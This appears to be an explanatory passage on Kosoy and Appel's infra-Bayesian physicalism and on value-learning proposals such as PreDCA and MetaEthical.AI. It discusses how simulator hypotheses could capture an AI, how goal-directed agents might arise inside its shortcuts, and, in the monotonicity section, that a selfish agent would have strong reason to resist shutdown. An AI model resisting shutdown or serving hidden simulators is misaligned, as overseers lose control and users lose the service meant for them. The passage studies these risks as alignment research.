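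None of these hypotheses describes a camera or specifies which light counts as red. The agent gets the prediction "I will see red" from hypothesis A by checking whether the arm would move if R's output changed. A Cartesian version of A would need extra instructions for turning the state of the room into the agent's input.

The construction that does this in general is the bridge transform. Let y be the true table, x the physical state, and α the set of tables that the physical world does not distinguish from y. When a hypothesis simply lists the pairs (y, x) that are possible, as A does, the transform allows a triple (y, α, x) under two conditions:

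- y is in α.
- (y′, x) is possible for every table y′ in α.

Suppose hypothesis A is true, the table is 01 and the arm is on the left. Then α can be {00, 01}, so the physical world fixes R's output and leaves G's open. α can't include 10, because the arm would then be on the right. Under hypothesis D, α can contain all four tables, so the world doesn't have to run either program.

Sometimes a program's output only changes the odds. Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of physical states when the output is 0 and when it is 1. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* proves that, if the agent has no idea what the program outputs, then:

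highest probability that the program is not running = Σₓ min(P₀(x), P₁(x))

If a lamp is on with probability 0.9 when the output is 0 and 0.3 when it is 1, the sum is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The world therefore runs the program with probability at least 0.6.

Sets of distributions are essential here. An agent that is certain what 2 + 2 equals has no alternative answer to compare it with, so every universe would pass the test for computing 2 + 2. With single distributions, the transform fails in roughly this way, and its result is that all programs are always running.

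The toy world avoids a difficulty by stipulating that the arm follows R. In a realistic world, that link would have to follow from the laws of physics, because the robot's chips carry out the steps of its program. Kosoy told Filan that the prior allows any link between programs and physics, and that the agent uses evidence to narrow the possibilities down. Nobody knows how many bits it takes to specify the right link in a world like ours, and the claim that the bridge rule has been eliminated depends on that number being small.

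### How much of the simulators' advantage is left

In the earlier example with invented lengths, the simulators' program was 20 bits shorter than ours only because of its shorter address. Without the addresses, ours is 1,000 bits shorter.

This depends on the physical laws of the two universes, however. If both have the same laws, as Wei Dai assumed, the laws give neither hypothesis much advantage. If the simulators' laws are simpler than ours, their hypotheses could still outweigh the true one. Kosoy and Appel accept that attacks remain possible. They claim only that the simulators' hypotheses no longer overwhelm the true one, and that a cautious agent could therefore protect itself by acting only when its leading hypotheses agree.

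Building more replicas doesn't help the simulators, because a world either runs a program with a given input or doesn't. Kosoy doubts that the number of copies is well defined. Two servers in separate rooms may look like two copies of an AI, but it is unclear how many copies there are when one server computes every byte twice to catch errors, or when one has thicker wires.

False memories are also less useful to simulators. They could start a copy of an AI with false memories of 17 uneventful decisions. But Kosoy and Appel's agent plans for situations only if the world has actually run their whole history, so the simulators would first have to take it through all 17 decisions. Without this rule, the agent could never trust its memory enough to learn. The exact definition is tentative, and Kosoy and Appel have proved little about it so far.

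AIXI could not discover all this for itself, even though its list contains every computable hypothesis. A physicalist hypothesis has to refer to the agent's own program, and AIXI is uncomputable, so its program would be infinitely long. A computable Cartesian agent might be able to discover it. Kosoy suspects that this would create a new danger, because the hypothesis it found could be an agent with its own goals.

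### Why such an agent can never want less to happen

The agent's goals must also still make sense if its theory of physics changes. Each hypothesis has its own set of physical states, so a goal defined on one set means nothing in another, and a translation between them would again be a bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel therefore define goals over which programs the world runs and what they output. For a diamond maximiser, the agent's designers choose a theory of physics that can define diamond. A possible history counts as real if the world runs the computation that simulates it, and the agent looks at how much diamond the real histories contain. Kosoy and Appel do not yet know how to do this if the theory involves chance.

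An agent of this kind can't distinguish a thing from a simulation of it, so a simulated Ana would count exactly as much as the Ana at the keyboard. Kosoy told Filan that some people may find this objectionable, while others may find it liberating because they no longer have to ask whether we are real if our world is a simulation.

A stranger consequence is what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle: running more programs can never make things worse. Kosoy explains it with the red and green rooms. If U is the agent's utility, then:

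U(neither) ≤ U(red only) ≤ U(both)

U(neither) ≤ U(green only) ≤ U(both)

An agent may like the red room ten times as much as the green one, but it can't prefer seeing neither room to seeing the green one.

The principle follows from the bridge transform, which can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't. In the toy world, α could be {00, 01}, but the two conditions also allow {01} alone, in which case G runs as well. Kosoy and Appel defend this by pointing out that a more detailed description of the world might always reveal further computations. For example, structure below the level of quantum fields could be simulating people in pain without our knowing.

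Suppose an agent judges each action by its worst case, and its utility is −10 if a program that amounts to someone's suffering runs and 0 if it doesn't. Whatever the agent does, the program might be running somewhere. The worst case is therefore −10 for every action, and the agent makes no effort to prevent the suffering.

It follows that nothing can be worse than the destruction of everything, and that adding another world cut off from ours never does harm, however miserable its inhabitants. For a selfish agent the worst outcome is its own death, so it has a strong reason to resist being switched off. Human preferences do not seem to work this way, since most of us can imagine lives and worlds that would be worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel list four possible responses, starting with the one they find most plausible:

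- Only perfect physicalists have to obey the principle, and people are not perfect physicalists.
- The formalism is wrong. The obvious repair would stop the agent from benefiting when it learns about the world in finer detail.
- People who prefer death to some lives do so because they give some probability to an afterlife.
- The principle is right, and we should accept it.

They think the damage might be small in practice. An AI with such preferences would choose badly between destruction and something even worse, but it would face that choice only if something else had already gone terribly wrong. It might also see no harm in creating several separate worlds even if only some of them were good, though it would usually have no reason to do so. They say they may have overlooked other failures.

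In the goals that Kosoy and Appel construct, the best history that the world runs determines the score. If a simulated Ana elsewhere already has a perfect life, nothing the AI does for the Ana in front of it can raise the score. The theory would also allow a goal that adds up the value of all the programs, but Kosoy considers that more extreme.

Kosoy later called the clash with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every known solution requires accepting something philosophically strange. Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, doubts that a small change can fix this. He expects people to keep their ordinary intuitions about computations, including the idea that how many there are matters, and expects these intuitions to conflict with the AI's design even if the design is philosophically correct.

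Soto also objects to the test for which programs are running. Suppose one program tries to prove that a formal system is consistent and another tries to derive a contradiction from it. If the first succeeds, the second can't. A computer that runs only the first would still have been different if the second had given a different output, so the test counts both as running. In effect, the test finds the programs that the world contains information about, so an accurate enough forecast of Ana's evening might count as Ana actually living through it.

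### Looking for whoever switched the AI on

In 2022, Kosoy used this theory to design a complete proposal for an AI that serves its user. PreDCA stands for precursor detection, classification and assistance. The AI considers each hypothesis about the world and does the following:

1. It finds its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing.
2. It classifies them. If some are clearly neither humans, animals nor earlier AIs, it discards the hypothesis, because they are probably simulators.
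3. It works out what the human precursors want.
4. It combines their utility functions, and the results from the different hypotheses, into one goal and pursues that.

More exactly, an agent H is a precursor of the AI if some possible behavior by H would have kept the AI's program from running. Ana is a precursor because she could have left the machine off. The engineers who built its chips are also precursors, and so is Ana's grandmother, because Ana would not have existed without her.

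Kosoy suggests identifying the user among them by looking for the agent in closest contact with the AI. If the AI acted at random for a moment, one could measure how much information about its actions reaches each agent, and how soon. Ana can see every symbol on the screen, whereas an engineer in a distant factory sees nothing until much later. Measuring the information that flows from Ana to the AI is harder, because the AI can't detect every signal in her brain.

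The definition of a precursor also has a technical flaw. If a hypothesis makes it certain that Ana switched the machine on, supposing that she left it off contradicts the hypothesis and leaves no distribution to reason with. Kosoy suggests fixing this with vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave her decision open.

PreDCA uses Ana's role in the AI's history to refer to her, much as causal theories use a name's history. The AI's program serves as the landmark, as the random file does in QACI, so the authors don't have to store anything else. The AI uses Ana's behaviour before it existed to infer what she wants, so it can't change its goal by changing her.

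### Inferring what Ana wants from what she does

Kosoy infers a utility function by asking which goal an agent is surprisingly good at. Let π* be Ana's actual policy, which specifies what she would do in every situation, and let K(U) be the description length of a utility function U. The weight of U is:

weight(U) = 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[a random policy scores at least as high on U as π*]

A function gets a high weight if it is short and few random policies satisfy it as well as Ana does. Suppose she takes something from a basket 20 times. The basket always holds 16 kinds of fruit and vegetable, four of them red, and she always takes a red one, though not always the same kind. With invented description lengths, three candidates compare as follows:

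| What Ana might want | Description length | Chance that random choices do as well | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything at all | 5 bits | 1 | 1/32 |
| red things | 30 bits | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 1,024 |
| exactly these 20 things in this order | 80 bits | 2⁻⁸⁰ | 1 |

The formula chooses red things, as most people would. But a critic asked what happens when the last candidate is "act exactly like this brain". A policy covers every situation Ana might meet, and these can far outnumber the bits needed to describe her brain. If that description takes a billion bits and the policy consists of two billion yes-or-no choices, a random policy matches her brain with probability 2 to the power of minus two billion. This candidate's weight is then 2 to the power of a billion, and the AI concludes that Ana's only wish is to behave as she does.

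Kosoy's remedy is to draw the random policies from a simplicity prior, which makes short programs more likely. The billion-bit program for Ana's brain then has a probability of around 2 to the power of minus a billion, so the weight of "act exactly like this brain" can't rise much above 1.

This seems right, but it also reduces the weights of sensible candidates. "Always take a red thing" is a short program. If it is 35 bits long, its probability is at least 2⁻³⁵, and the weight of "red things" falls from 1,024 to at most 32. That is a lead of at most five bits, which the choice of universal machine could reverse.

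Another critic worries about functions that Ana serves equally well. One might define happiness as certain chemicals in the brain, and another might define it as people would after long reflection. An ordinary person's behaviour promotes both to about the same degree, so the formula favours whichever is shorter, probably the one about chemicals. An AI that maximised those chemicals might put everyone's brain in a vat.

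### How PreDCA is meant to exclude simulators

If the AI is in a simulation, the simulators could have chosen not to run it, so PreDCA detects them as precursors of the AI. To tell them from people, Kosoy would measure each precursor's intelligence and computing power, and compare the precursor with a rough model of the human mind.

Soto doubts that the model would help much. It would have to be very precise, because the range of possible simulators is vast and some may be very similar to humans. It could describe only how people think, not what they are made of, because describing human bodies would bring back the diamond maximiser's problem. His main worry is that the AI still has to search an enormous space of hypotheses and remove the dangerous ones with approximate filters, as in many other proposals.

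Kosoy has since suggested that the filter may be unnecessary. In ordinary probability theory, Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior can't knowingly disagree about the probability of an event. Cartesian agents don't have the same prior, because each one's hypotheses are about its own inputs. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents will agree if they live in the same world, are in close contact and start with similar priors. For the AI never to detect a simulation, the simulation would have to contain everything the AI sees, including Ana's reactions to the AI's actions. It would therefore contain a detailed Ana, who should find the simulation hypothesis as plausible as the AI does. Ana would then be at the keyboard in every hypothesis that the AI took seriously.

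Nobody has proved this. A simulated Ana might be too crude for the AI's test to recognise her as an agent. The theorem might also require that the two already have similar utility functions, in which case it would assume what PreDCA is supposed to achieve.

Other participants in the discussion pointed out that a real AI would use shortcuts instead of examining every hypothesis, and that something with its own goals could develop inside those shortcuts without being part of any hypothesis. Kosoy answers that the AI should use a learning algorithm that provably finds the right hypothesis with high probability, but no such algorithm exists yet.

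### MetaEthical.AI, which starts with the right model

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI (2019) assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including every adult human brain in it, and so leaves out the search for our world. Under these assumptions, Ku formally defines what people's concepts refer to and what they value.

The AI first assigns a decision algorithm to each brain. The algorithm has to match the brain's causal processes and compress the person's behaviour as well as possible, and among those that do, the AI favours algorithms that make the person reasonable. The AI then works out what the algorithm's symbols refer to. A sensation refers to its own occurrence, and all other concepts refer through their logical and causal relations to sensations. Ana's concept of tea, for example, might refer to whatever normally causes a certain smell and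 taste.

Kripke doubted that anyone could state the conditions for reference without using the notion of reference, and Ku's definition is an attempt to do so. The causal model also helps with Newman's objection, because an algorithm has to match what causes what in the brain, which rules out relations that someone has merely listed.

Ku's approach also handles the two kinds of happiness better. PreDCA's formula measures how well Ana's behaviour serves each candidate, whereas Ku's AI examines her decision algorithm. That algorithm includes the way she decides what to value, so the AI can work out what she would value by her own standards. If she would reject the vat by those standards, the AI has a reason to reject it too.

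All this depends on the AI's model of the world. An AI that had to learn its model would face the diamond maximiser's problem again, because it would still have to find the causes, the brains and Ana in whatever it had learned. If it settled on a model of a universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, Ku's method might interpret those inhabitants' concepts perfectly, and the AI would serve them instead of us. Even in a nearly correct model, small errors in a brain's wiring might lead to a different decision algorithm.

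PreDCA tries to learn a model of the world, but its method of inferring people's values is much cruder than Ku's. The two proposals could in principle be combined, with physicalist hypotheses providing the model and Ku's definitions interpreting the people in it. But Ku's method needs causal relations between particular physical events, and Kosoy and Appel's goals are about programs, so someone would have to work out how the programs relate to those events.

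### Work on the theory since PreDCA

Kosoy's 2023 status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, renamed PreDCA "Physicalist Superimitation" and still called it hypothesised. Kosoy and Appel had shown that their theory gives the usual results for certain Cartesian problems. But they had not proved that a physicalist agent learns well, and good learning was one of the main reasons for getting rid of bridge rules.

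The later theorems concern learning with sets of distributions. They bound an agent's regret, which is how much it loses by having to learn the right hypothesis instead of knowing it from the start. In a master's thesis, Kosoy proved bounds for a simple class of problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) covers a much broader class and determines for which problems an agent's average loss shrinks at a reasonable rate, but does not consider how much computation the agent would need. These agents still receive inputs through a channel and do not look for themselves in a world, so the results support the foundations of PreDCA but do not cover the part that has to find Ana.

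Kosoy has also sketched how the theory could handle quantum physics. In this version, every measurable quantity has a definite value, and each possible value has its usual quantum probability. The hypothesis does not specify how different quantities are correlated. The agent plans for the worst case, in which the world runs as few programs as these probabilities allow. Kosoy told Filan that this should reproduce the standard predictions, but had written out the proof only for some simple cases.

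Progress is slow partly because few people work on this approach. According to an update to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, there are still more problems ready to work on than researchers able to work on them. Several readers of the 2021 article said they wanted to understand it but could not follow the mathematics.
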